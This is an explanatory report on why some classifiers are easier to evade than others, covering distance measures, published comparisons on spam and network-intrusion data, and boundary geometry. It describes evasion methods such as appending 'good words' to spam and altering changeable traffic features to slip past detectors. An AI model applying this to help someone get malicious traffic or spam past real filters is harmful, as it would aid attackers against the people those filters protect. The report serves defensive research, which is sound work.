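# Why some classifiers are easier to evade than others: tree ensembles, linear models, naive Bayes and neural networks

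## What evasion is and how resistance to it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate email. Evasion means changing an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier mislabels it. Spammers, malware authors and network intruders have reason to do this. The classifiers they face include linear models, naive Bayes, decision trees, tree ensembles, kernel machines and neural networks. These types of classifier can reach similar accuracy when trained on the same data, yet some can be evaded with much smaller changes to the input than others. Published comparisons disagree about which types are easier to evade.

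*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek) describes a common way to get a blocked spam message past a filter. The spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged and appends words that occur mostly in legitimate email. The filter adds up the evidence from every word, so enough added words outweigh the pitch. A human reader still sees an advertisement, with some stray text at the end.

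A network intruder can change only some of the features that a detection system measures for each connection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) worked out which ones an attacker could alter without breaking the connection. The attacker can increase the number of bytes sent by inserting empty packets, but decreasing it might damage the attack itself. The attacker can also freely set the time-to-live value (how many hops a packet may make before routers discard it), but cannot change the protocol, because a connection switched from TCP to UDP stops working. In one of their two datasets, Alhajjar et al. counted only 23 of 196 features as changeable.

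### The evasion problem

Spammer and intruder both want a small change that flips the label. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input as a list of feature values, x′ the altered input, c the classifier and d some measure of distance:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

The evasion cost of x is the smallest distance that solves the problem. Geometrically, it is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the set of points where the label changes. Restrictions like the fixed protocol shrink the set of x′ the attacker can search, so they can raise the evasion cost but never lower it.

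Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, instead fix a budget, the largest distance the attacker may travel, and look for the input within it that scores as benign by the widest margin. They seek a wide margin because a defender can catch an input that has only just crossed the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. The distance represents the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. This report does not cover tampering with the training data, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) classes separately as poisoning.

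### Four distances

Suppose a filter counts four words, and a spammer adds three copies of the first word and deletes four copies of the second. The change vector is (3, −4, 0, 0). The table also shows a second change, which adds two copies of each word.

| Distance | What it measures | (3, −4, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | total change | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8 |
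| L2 | straight-line change | √(9 + 16) = 5 | √16 = 4 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one feature | 4 | 2 |

The first change is smaller by L0 and L1, the second by L2 and L-infinity. An attacker minimising L0 will alter a few features by as much as necessary, while one minimising L-infinity will change every feature a little. If features can only be 0 or 1, as when a filter records whether a word is present, the choice of measure matters less. L1 then equals L0, L2 is the square root of L0, and L-infinity is 1 for every change, so it can't be used to compare their sizes.

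The choice of distance can change whether a model appears hard to evade. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees to withstand L0 changes. The resulting model was the hardest to evade in their comparison under L0, but it was easier to evade than the original boosted trees under the other three distances.

### How each learner reaches a decision

**Logistic regression** multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results: f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ. It then converts this score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), which equals one half when the score is zero (Faouzi and Colliot, 2023, *Classic machine learning methods*). The decision boundary is therefore a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Training picks the weights that make the training labels most probable. Adding one unit to feature j changes the score by wⱼ, whatever the starting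 input. The "maximum entropy" filter in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments is logistic regression under another name.

**Naive Bayes** estimates how often each feature value occurs within each class. To classify a new input, it multiplies together, for each class, the probabilities of the input's feature values and the class's overall share of the data, then picks the class with the larger product. This is valid only if the features are unrelated once the class is known. *Naive Bayes*, a page in the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, calls this conditional independence assumption the "naive" part. Real email constantly violates the assumption, and two words that always appear together still count as two separate pieces of evidence.

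**A decision tree** is a branching series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. An input starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each test result, and ends at a leaf, which holds a label or a number. The tests divide the space of inputs into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The tree's output is the same everywhere inside a box, but a tiny change that takes an input across a threshold can move it into a box with the opposite label.

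**Bagged trees** are an ensemble of trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data in which some examples appear several times and others not at all. The ensemble averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote.

A random forest modifies bagging by letting the training algorithm choose from only a random subset of the features at every split, so the trees differ more from one another. The forest that Kantchelian and colleagues attacked had 80 trees, up to 22 levels deep.

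**Boosted trees** are trained one after another, each fitted to the earlier ones' errors. The ensemble adds up the trees' leaf values and takes the label from the sign of the sum. The trees are usually shallow and numerous. The boosted model in the same comparison had 1,000 trees, each four levels deep.

A **kernel machine**, such as a support vector machine, compares the input x with stored training examples. Biggio and colleagues write its score as Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), αᵢ is the weight it received in training, b is a constant, and k is the kernel, a function that measures similarity. The common RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), decreases as the squared L2 distance grows, at a rate set by γ, so the boundary can curve around clusters of examples. With a linear kernel, the score is a weighted sum of the input features plus b.

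**A neural network** computes weighted sums in layers. In the simplest version that Biggio and colleagues attack, each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the features and passes it through a sigmoid, and the output unit does the same with the hidden units' results. The boundary can be very complicated, but the score is smooth, so an attacker can calculate its slope at any point and see which features to change and in which direction. Linear and RBF kernel scores have slopes too, but a tree's score does not, because it is flat inside each box and jumps at the edges.

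### Two classifiers called naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is a family of classifiers whose members have different kinds of decision boundaries. One member is a spam filter that records only whether each word is present. If a word occurs in a share p of spam and a share q of legitimate email, it adds log(p/q) to the log-odds of spam when present and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) when absent. Because there are only two possible values, the word's contribution exactly equals a constant plus a weight times x, where x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Summing these contributions over all words gives a score of the same form as that of logistic regression. The two learners differ in how training sets the weights.

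Stanford NLP's *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* shows that naive Bayes on word counts is also linear. The same textbook page gives an example of a small linear classifier that identifies news stories about interest rates. The word "rate" has weight 0.67, "discount" 0.46, "dlrs" −0.71 and "world" −0.35, with a threshold of zero. A story containing those four words scores 0.07, so the classifier accepts it. Adding the word "sees", which has weight −0.33, lowers the score to −0.26, so one added word is enough to evade the classifier.

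Gaussian naive Bayes handles continuous measurements by assuming that within each class every feature follows a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The logarithm of a bell curve contains a squared term, so each feature contributes α + βx + γx² to the score. *A Theoretical Analysis of Logistic Regression and Bayesian Classifiers* (2021) derives this for a single feature and notes that the equation becomes linear if the variances are the same in both classes. Otherwise the boundary is generally quadratic. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) reaches the same result through quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a multi-dimensional bell curve to each class. Gaussian naive Bayes is the version of that method that leaves out correlations between features.

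An attacker can evade Gaussian naive Bayes by changing a feature, then get caught again by changing it too much. Suppose benign and malicious traffic are equally common, and a feature averages 0 in both, with a standard deviation of 1 for benign traffic and 2 for malicious traffic. The classifier then labels values between about −1.36 and 1.36 benign and all others malicious. An attacker who starts at −2 evades detection by raising the feature by between about 0.64 and 3.36, but is caught if they raise it further. This doesn't happen with a linear score, where moving a feature further in a helpful direction keeps helping.

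Researchers often report results for "naive Bayes" without saying which kind they mean. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* compares five versions and notes that anti-spam researchers do not always acknowledge that there are several. Alhajjar and colleagues list the parameters of their support vector machine and decision tree, but describe their naive Bayes model as having "the default settings". Scikit-learn, the library they used, offers five naive Bayes classifiers, each with its own defaults. The Gaussian version is the natural guess for network measurements.

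### Three measures, and why they disagree

Evasion cost is defined for a single input, so a study has to summarise it over many inputs, usually with a mean or median. Evasion rate is the share of altered malicious inputs that the classifier labels as benign. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs, including benign ones, that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed budget.

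Suppose two spam filters are tested on ten spam messages and ten legitimate ones. Both filters block all ten spam messages before any attack. Changing one word gets six of them past filter A, while the other four need 20 changed words. Each spam message needs four changed words to get past filter B. No change of three words makes filter A block a legitimate message. Filter B wrongly blocks two legitimate messages before any change, and changing three words makes it block another five.

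| Measure | Filter A | Filter B | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean evasion cost on spam | 8.6 words | 4 words | A |
| Median evasion cost on spam | 1 word | 4 words | B |
| Evasion rate, budget of 3 words | 60% | 0% | B |
| Evasion rate, budget of 5 words | 60% | 100% | A |
| Robust accuracy, budget of 3 words | 70% | 65% | A |

The filters are the same in every row. Four messages that are very hard to get past filter A raise its mean but not its median. The evasion rate depends on whether the attacker's budget is above or below four words. Robust accuracy also counts filter B's errors on legitimate email, though a spammer has no interest in getting that email blocked.

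The ranking of real models also changes with the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested image-recognition networks that had the same design and differed only in training. They measured the budget by L-infinity distance, in steps of 1/255 of the colour scale. Of four networks trained for robustness, the one given adversarial training (training on altered inputs) had the highest robust accuracy at a budget of one step, 62%. At eight steps it had the lowest, 8%, while the best of the four had 27%. They also reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported results for a single budget.

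A robustness curve plots, for every budget ε, the share of inputs that a classifier already gets wrong or can be made to get wrong by a change within that budget. Robust accuracy at a given budget is one minus the height of the curve there. If two classifiers' curves never cross, the one with the lower curve is more robust for that distance measure and set of inputs, but if they cross, the answer depends on the attacker's budget.

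Measured resistance also depends on how a study treats inputs that the classifier got wrong before they were altered, and on the classifier's threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues measured evasion cost only on 100 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. Alhajjar and colleagues included the errors. On one of their datasets, the decision tree passed 47% of malicious connections as normal before any were altered, and the neural network passed 27%, so an evasion rate of 50% would be an increase of 3 percentage points for the tree and 23 for the network. The threshold matters because a filter that blocks nearly everything is hard to evade but useless. Biggio and colleagues therefore set every classifier to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files before comparing how much malware each one missed. Lowd and Meek fixed the false alarm rate at 10%, and found their filters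 more vulnerable at 5%.

### Direct, query-based and transfer attacks

All three measures also depend on who searches for the change and how, so a weak attack makes a classifier look stronger than it is. If an attack finds an evasion at distance 5, the evasion cost is at most 5, but a better search might have found one at 2.

A direct attack searches for inputs that evade the classifier being tested, using that classifier itself. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. The attacker can then follow the gradient of the classifier's score or give the evasion problem to a solver.

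A query-based attack is also direct, but the attacker sees only the classifier's output, which may be a confidence score or just a label. Using Hotmail messages from 2004, Lowd and Meek showed that a spammer can find words that help spam through a filter from labels alone. The spammer changes a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time, submitting each version, until the label flips. The result is a message that is only just classified as spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that flips the label back is a good word, and will help other spam through as well. Against their logistic regression filter, getting half of the blocked spam through took 149 words from a list guessed from public text without queries, 20 words from a list built with about 4,300 queries, and 9 words from one built with about 69,000. In 2025, NIST reported that recent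 query-based attacks on classifiers typically take fewer than 1,000 queries.

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters an input to evade one classifier and then tries it on another, usually because they can't work on the target directly. Biggio and colleagues had their attacker train a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target, which had been trained on 500. With no other access to the target, this attacker evaded it almost as often as one with perfect knowledge of it.

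Transfer can also fail badly, and the failure is easy to mistake for robustness. Alhajjar and colleagues searched for changes that would fool a vote of four models, then tested the altered connections on eleven. Seven of these, including boosted trees, were not part of the vote, so for them this was a transfer attack. On one dataset, the boosted trees classified 32% of the malicious connections as normal before alteration, but only 1% after one of the search methods had altered them. An attacker who could see how the boosted trees responded would have done better to leave the connections unaltered.

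## Published comparisons rank the learners differently

In 2020, Alhajjar and colleagues trained eleven classifiers on each of two public collections of network traffic, altered the malicious connections in four ways, and counted how many each classifier labeled as normal. With one method, gradient-boosted trees were the hardest classifier to evade on the first collection and the easiest on the second. Other comparisons disagree with this one and with each other. Two of them used traffic from the same source, but a random forest caught none of the altered attacks in one and nearly all of them in the other.

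### Eleven classifiers on two collections of traffic

The older collection, NSL-KDD, is a revision of the KDD99 benchmark. It has four types of attack, and its normal traffic no longer resembles what networks carry. UNSW-NB15 came more than fifteen years later and has nine types, many of them designed to leave little trace. The attacker could change 29 of about 120 features in NSL-KDD and 23 of 196 in UNSW-NB15. The attacker could only increase numerical features in NSL-KDD, but could also decrease a few in UNSW-NB15.

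The simplest of the four methods raised as many as 15 changeable features to random values and kept the best of 250 attempts for each connection. The genetic algorithm started from many altered copies of a connection, swapped parts between them, changed some values at random, and favoured the copies that looked most benign when choosing the next generation. The particle swarm moved 200 copies through the space of possible values, pulling each towards the best point it had found and the best point any of them had found. The last method was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces new values for the changeable features and a second learns to spot the results.

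The table gives evasion rates in percent. Nearest neighbour here labels an input by the three most similar training examples. Linear discriminant analysis is the version of discriminant analysis that assumes both classes have the same spread, so its boundary is flat.

| Classifier | Guided the search | NSL-KDD, unaltered | NSL-KDD, swarm | NSL-KDD, random | UNSW-NB15, unaltered | UNSW-NB15, swarm | UNSW-NB15, random |
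|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | yes | 35.78 | 94.37 | 46.41 | 0.37 | 96.85 | 77.67 |
| Decision tree | yes | 46.89 | 91.75 | 91.13 | 0.14 | 96.85 | 99.53 |
| Naive Bayes | yes | 40.87 | 83.00 | 80.39 | 33.06 | 83.66 | 32.90 |
| Nearest neighbour | yes | 34.54 | 54.59 | 69.32 | 3.82 | 23.56 | 10.64 |
| Random forest | no | 37.81 | 34.01 | 45.53 | 0.64 | 9.55 | 46.04 |
| Bagging | no | 28.78 | 54.81 | 41.64 | 2.91 | 97.83 | 99.30 |
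| Gradient boosting | no | 32.03 | 1.02 | 33.49 | 0.55 | 98.06 | 99.39 |
| Logistic regression | no | 37.57 | 14.19 | 36.63 | 2.51 | 86.96 | 88.77 |
| Linear discriminant | no | 39.66 | 99.99 | 96.19 | 0.21 | 85.68 | 55.09 |
| Quadratic discriminant | no | 44.21 | 56.26 | 61.86 | 10.18 | 4.77 | 30.42 |
| Neural network | no | 26.95 | 44.43 | 38.87 | 0.63 | 11.74 | 55.10 |

The swarm columns are misleading unless read alongside the unaltered ones. On NSL-KDD, the classifiers missed an average of 37% of unaltered attacks, compared with 5% on UNSW-NB15. Even the most accurate model on NSL-KDD, the neural network, labelled only 83% of all connections correctly. Swarm changes got about 83% of attacks past naive Bayes on both collections, but this was a rise of 42 percentage points on one and 51 on the other.

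On NSL-KDD, logistic regression let through 14% of the connections altered by the swarm, less than half its rate for unaltered ones. All four methods lowered its rate on that dataset. Like the 1% for gradient boosting, described earlier, this is a failed transfer and not good evidence that the classifier is hard to evade. On UNSW-NB15, logistic regression and gradient boosting let through almost none of the unaltered connections but most of those altered by the swarm.

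### How the design shaped the ranking

The genetic and swarm searches targeted the vote of four models (the rows marked "yes"), so the attacks on the other seven were transfer attacks. On NSL-KDD, the swarm's average evasion rate was 81% against those four models and 44% against the rest. On UNSW-NB15, the rates were 75% and 56%.

Whether a model was part of the vote explains only some of the pattern. Linear discriminant analysis passed 99.99% of the swarm's connections on NSL-KDD even though it was not in the vote. Nearest neighbour, one of the four voting models, passed only 24% on UNSW-NB15. The vote averaged the four models' probabilities, so a connection could evade it by evading the other three, even if nearest neighbour still flagged it. Rates also varied widely among models outside the vote. Bagging and random forests are closely related, but their rates on UNSW-NB15 differ by 88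 percentage points.

The ranking of the same models depends on the method used to make the changes. On NSL-KDD, switching from the swarm to the GAN raised the share of connections that the random forest let through from 34% to 86%, but lowered the share for linear discriminant analysis from 99.99% to 55%. On UNSW-NB15, the same switch lowered the support vector machine's rate from 97% to 22% and raised the neural network's from 12% to 54%.

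Alhajjar and colleagues didn't look for small changes because, they argue, nobody inspects network traffic by eye, so an attacker doesn't need to keep a change inconspicuous. This is reasonable for an intruder, but it means the table doesn't show how much an input must change to evade each classifier. A classifier that fails after a tiny change can have the same evasion rate as one that fails only after 15 features reach their limits.

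The single decision tree was easy to evade with every attack method. Random changes evaded it 99.53% of the time on UNSW-NB15, and every method succeeded at least 91% of the time on both collections. The tree's settings probably contributed. They allowed 20 levels of tests but required each split to reduce entropy, a measure of how mixed the two classes are, by at least 0.1. With two classes, entropy starts at no more than 1 and the reductions can't add up to more than that, so the tree could contain at most ten tests. An attacker who can change 15 features at once has a good chance of changing one that such a small tree relies on. The result may not apply to larger trees.

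The authors did not tune any of the eleven models, because they wanted to compare many types rather than the best version of each. They recommend against using support vector machines and decision trees for intrusion detection because both had evasion rates above 90%. However, both were among the four models that guided the searches, which weakens the recommendation, particularly for the support vector machine. The authors say they do not know why some classifiers were harder to evade than others, and they leave the question to future work.

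### The same traffic, opposite results

In *SIGMA*, Msika, Quintero and Khomh (2019) used traffic from CICIDS2017, a benchmark with 11 types of attack, and sorted the attacks into four groups. For each group, they trained a neural network, a random forest, a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier to separate attacks from benign traffic. They then trained a GAN directly against each classifier in turn.

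The random forest was the most accurate of the four on unaltered attacks, catching at least 99.8% in every group, but it and naive Bayes caught none of the altered ones. The support vector machine caught 47% of the altered distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target at once, and the neural network caught 30%. The ranking comes almost entirely from that group, because no classifier caught more than 6% in the other three. Weaker alterations might have separated the models better.

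A second experiment in the same paper ranked the classifiers differently. Msika and colleagues placed another model of the same type in front of each classifier to detect the GAN's output, and retrained it over several rounds, each with a newly trained GAN. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine caught every altered denial-of-service attack from the second round onwards. The random forest caught 51% in the second round, 99% in the third and 18% in the fourth before reaching 100%. Naive Bayes tied for first here after tying for last in the earlier experiment, but the task was different because the added models were learning to spot generated traffic.

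Seven years later, Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested a random forest on a corrected release of the same benchmark and found it almost impossible to evade. Zaro set every classifier to raise false alarms on 1% of benign traffic and attacked each one directly with queries. Under the loosest limit on changes to the traffic, the forest still caught 99.8% of the altered attacks, and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, caught 99.3%. The two neural networks did much worse, with a convolutional network catching 18.7% and a transformer 66.7%. An exact search for evasions largely confirmed the tree figures. Under a tighter limit, which let a typical feature roughly double, all four models caught more than 90%, so most of the difference appeared only when larger changes were allowed.

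The two attackers had very different powers. Msika and colleagues kept six or seven of 70 features fixed, depending on the type of attack, and let the GAN set the rest. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee the resulting records describe plausible attacks. Zaro's attacker could change 42 of 82 features, and even the largest budget limited a typical feature to about a fivefold change. The other 40 included everything about the server's replies. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on these features, but has not checked.

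*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) also used UNSW-NB15, the dataset on which swarm changes got past gradient boosting 98% of the time. Its attack moves malicious connections step by step towards the benign ones, which raised the share that XGBoost missed from 0.1% to 55%. A version of the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same task, held up better. The experiment did not include a random forest, so it doesn't show whether forests would have been as vulnerable as XGBoost.

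*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) did compare the two, using three query-based attacks on four security datasets, including UNSW-NB15 and a set of phishing web addresses. ZOO nudges each feature slightly to estimate the slope of the classifier's score. HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's labels to find the decision boundary and move along it. Square Attack tries random changes to groups of features and keeps those that make the classifier do worse. The figures below are accuracies averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, so a higher figure means the classifier is harder to evade.

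| Attack | Phishing, random forest | Phishing, XGBoost | UNSW-NB15, random forest | UNSW-NB15, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| ZOO | 0.915 | 0.980 | 0.806 | 0.886 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.805 | 0.653 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| Square Attack | 0.793 | 0.362 | 0.184 | 0.299 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost appears almost immune to ZOO but loses most of its accuracy under Square Attack. A small change to the input usually leaves a boosted-tree score unchanged, so ZOO has no slope to follow. Under Square Attack, the random forest does much better than XGBoost on the phishing data but worse on UNSW-NB15. Changing either the attack or the dataset can therefore reverse the order of the two ensembles. The forest's figure on UNSW-NB15 may be so low because the attacker could change every feature, including ones that a real intruder couldn't.

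### What the columns measure

Comparing classifiers within a column of a results table assumes that they all took the same test. In Rajhans and Khawarev's results on UNSW-NB15, one column combines two attacks. The tree models were tested with ZOO, and the neural network with a single step along the slope of its error, calculated with full knowledge of the model. The random forest's 0.806 and the network's 0.692 in that column are therefore not comparable. The network's score is also not comparable with the forest's 0.184 under Square Attack, because the network was never tested with that attack.

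A more common mismatch is to attack neural networks or linear models directly and trees only by transfer. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) gives the attacker full knowledge of its neural networks, but only a substitute model for its random forest. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), which uses images, likewise tests its random forest on changes prepared against a logistic regression.

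On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the forest's robust accuracy was 67%, compared with 86% for logistic regression and 76% for a linear support vector machine. At a budget of 0.1, the forest had the highest robust accuracy at 29%, while logistic regression had 3% and the support vector machine less than 1%. The forest ranked last at the small budget even though it was the only one not attacked directly, so its true robust accuracy there could only be lower. Its lead at the large budget may exist only because the attack transferred poorly to it.

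In other comparisons, the learners are almost equally easy to evade. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, designed an attack for structured data that needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It estimates which features contribute most to a prediction and changes those first, for up to ten rounds. They tested it on five datasets against logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees and several transformer models. It succeeded on between 95% and 100% of inputs for every model on every dataset. Their main table gives only accuracy before the attack, although its caption lists accuracy after the attack.

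The remaining column gives the average number of rounds, which might serve as a rough measure of resistance. On two of the datasets, every model except one version of RoBERTa averaged ten, the maximum allowed. On the other three, the ranking of the models changes between datasets. On tic-tac-toe positions, the attack took 3.6 rounds against the random forest and 7.5 against the single tree, but on balance-scale data it took 6.4 against the forest and 3.3 against the tree. The number of rounds also doesn't measure how far the attack moved an input, because the attack changes influential features by more than others.

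Kazoom and colleagues compare their results on credit card approvals with earlier ones from Agarwal and Ratha (2021), in *Black-Box Adversarial Entry in Finance through Credit Card Fraud Detection*. The earlier attack succeeded far less often against a decision tree (32%) than against a linear support vector machine (86%), but the newer attack succeeded against a decision tree 96% of the time. Agarwal and Ratha altered features with arithmetic operations, without regard to the target classifier, whereas the newer attack queries each classifier. The two trees also differed in accuracy before any attack, at 85% and 77%, so more than the attack differed between the two results.

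Averaging over many datasets doesn't produce a stable ranking either. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) reports the average loss of accuracy on 27 tabular datasets when an attacker has to stay close to real training examples. When the attacker could move within a region set by the three most similar examples, nearest neighbour lost the most, 36 percentage points, and logistic regression the least, 11. A single tree and two boosted-tree programs lost between 20 and 22. With a tighter limit based on one example, nearest neighbour lost the least, 4 points, while logistic regression lost 5 and the tree models 12 to 14. Logistic regression did well in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with its 87% evasion rate on UNSW-NB15, though the two attackers had little in common.

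A model family such as neural networks can be too broad to rank as a whole. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) covers XGBoost, several neural networks designed for tables, and large models pretrained on many tables. It measures each model's recall under attack, which is the share of positive cases the model still catches. Outside the pretrained group, the most robust model, STG, and the least robust, TabNet, were both neural networks.

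### Five candidate explanations

The puzzle is why classifiers with similar accuracy differ so much in how easily an attacker can evade them, and why the order changes from one comparison to the next. There are five main candidates:

- **Boundary shape:** boxes, flat planes and curves may leave different amounts of room between a typical malicious input and the nearest point where the label changes.
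- **Spread of weight:** a classifier that relies on a few features may be easy to evade because the attacker has to change only those few.
- **Capacity:** a learner that can represent only simple functions may be unable to draw a boundary that keeps its distance from the data, however well it is trained.
- **Data and permitted changes:** the order may depend mostly on which features are informative in a given dataset and whether the attacker can alter them.
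- **The attack:** some learners may look strong only because the researchers used an attack that works badly on them.

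## The view that the shape of the decision boundary decides

The smallest change an input needs to evade a classifier is its distance from the decision boundary, so anyone who knows where the boundary is can work out that change for every input, without knowing which learner produced the boundary or what confidence scores it gives. On this view, some learners are easier to evade than others because they produce differently shaped boundaries. Logistic regression produces a flat boundary, a decision tree a stepped one, and a kernel machine or neural network usually a curved one. The view also explains some of the disagreement between published comparisons, because a boundary can be close to an input under one distance measure and far from it under another.

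### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier's score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, w·x the weighted sum and b a constant. If an attacker adds a change δ to the input, the score moves by w·δ. To reach the boundary, where the score is zero, the attacker needs a δ with w·δ = −f(x). The size of the smallest such δ measures how hard it is to evade the classifier from x.

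A standard result, Hölder's inequality, limits how far a change of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ (size of δ) × (dual norm of w)

The dual norm is a measure of how large the weights are, and which measure applies depends on how the attacker measures changes. Some δ always reaches the limit exactly, so

evasion cost = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w)

| Attacker's distance | Dual norm of w | Cheapest change |
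|---|---|---|
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared weights | change each feature in proportion to its weight |
| L-infinity | sum of the weights, ignoring signs | change every feature by the same amount, in whichever direction helps |
| L1 | largest weight, ignoring signs | change only the feature with the largest weight |

Suppose two linear classifiers each give the same input, which has 100 features, a score of 10. One gives every feature a weight of 1, while the other gives a single feature a weight of 10 and ignores the other 99.

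| Evasion cost | 100 weights of 1 | One weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 10 / 10 = 1 | 10 / 10 = 1 |
| L-infinity | 10 / 100 = 0.1 | 10 / 10 = 1 |
| L1 | 10 / 1 = 10 | 10 / 10 = 1 |

The two classifiers are equally hard to evade by L2 distance. The one with equal weights is ten times easier to evade by L-infinity distance, because 100 changes of 0.1 add up to 10, but ten times harder by L1 distance, because each unit of change moves its score by only 1. Two studies using different distances could therefore rank the classifiers in opposite orders and both be right. L0 distance doesn't separate them if features can take any value, since a large enough change to one feature evades either. If no feature can move by more than 1, the attacker has to change ten features to evade the classifier with equal weights and one to evade the other.

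A high score does not by itself mean that evasion requires a large change to the input. Dividing a linear model's weights and constant by ten cuts a score of 10 to 1, and in logistic regression it cuts the predicted probability from 99.995% to 73%. The boundary does not move, so evasion still requires the same change to the input.

Resistance to random noise is also a poor guide to how easily a classifier can be evaded. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for a random change to have a non-negligible chance of flipping a linear classifier's label, it must be longer than the best-aimed change by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of features. This is because most of a random change runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't bring the input closer to it. On images of handwritten digits, the smallest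 change that flipped their linear support vector machine's label had an average length of 0.08, but random changes had to reach a length of 0.97 before more than 1% of them flipped it.

### Steps instead of a plane

A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes, one for each leaf, so each flat piece of its boundary is perpendicular to one feature's axis. To enter a given box, an attacker moves each feature that lies outside the box's range to the nearest edge of that range and leaves the other features alone. The smallest change that evades the tree is the smallest such move into any box with a different label. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives an algorithm that finds this minimum exactly for a single tree by going through the leaves once. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) extends the calculation to all four distances.

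Suppose a tree labels a message as spam, and two benign boxes are nearby. To reach box A, the spammer has to lower one feature by 0.3 and raise another by 0.4. To reach box B, the spammer has to change a single feature by 0.6.

| Distance | To box A | To box B | Evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

This calculation does not use the tree's confidence. A leaf may hold a thousand training messages, all of them spam, and a new message in that leaf may still be 0.001 from the threshold that separates it from a benign leaf. In a linear model, by contrast, an input with twice another's score is always twice as far from the boundary.

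Small changes to many features add up in a linear classifier, which is why changing every feature by 0.1 was enough to evade the one with 100 equal weights. In a tree, changes that cross no threshold have no effect, however many features they touch. But the path to a leaf at depth k tests at most k features, so the attacker never needs to change more than k to reach it. If a tree has a benign leaf at depth 3, an attacker who can freely set the features on its path can get any malicious input classified as benign by changing at most three features (an L0 distance of at most 3).

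An ensemble's boundary is also made of axis-parallel pieces, but its boxes are the overlaps between leaves of different trees, and there can be enormously many of them. Finding the exact size of the smallest change that evades the ensemble is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large ensemble.

### When a curve keeps its distance

Fawzi and colleagues built an example in which a flat boundary and a curved one are equally accurate but differ in how much an image must change to cross them. Each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Pixels on the line have the value 1 and the rest 0, plus a small amount a in every pixel of a vertical-line image and minus a in every pixel of a horizontal-line image. A linear classifier can't recognise a line's orientation in these images, but it can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels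 to measure brightness. With d pixels, its boundary lies √d × a from every image. For 2 × 2 images with a = 0.05, that distance is 0.1, a barely visible change.

For the same 2 × 2 images, their quadratic classifier amounts to multiplying two differences:

(top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right)

The score is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one, and the brightness shift cancels out. The score is zero only when one of the two differences is zero. Each difference is a linear score with weights 1 and −1, so the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.71, away by the L2 formula. The quadratic classifier is seven times harder to evade, and an attacker has to change the line itself.

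No accurate linear classifier could have been harder to evade than the brightness one. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a flat boundary separates them without error. The average distance from a class's points to the boundary then equals the distance from the class's mean to the boundary. The two means lie on opposite sides, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the distance between them. The average distance a point must move to evade the classifier is therefore at most half the distance between the means. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version that allows for errors and classes that aren't equally common, and a similar limit for quadratic classifiers. The quadratic limit depends on how much the classes differ in their average products of pairs of features. If two classes have the same means but different correlations, an accurate linear classifier must be fragile,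 while a quadratic one need not be.

These limits are upper bounds, and a trained classifier's robustness may be far below its bound. Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines to tell the digit 4 from the digit 5, and aeroplanes from cars. They scaled every image to length 1. Their search for the smallest change that evades the classifier was approximate, so the true L2 distances may be smaller than those shown.

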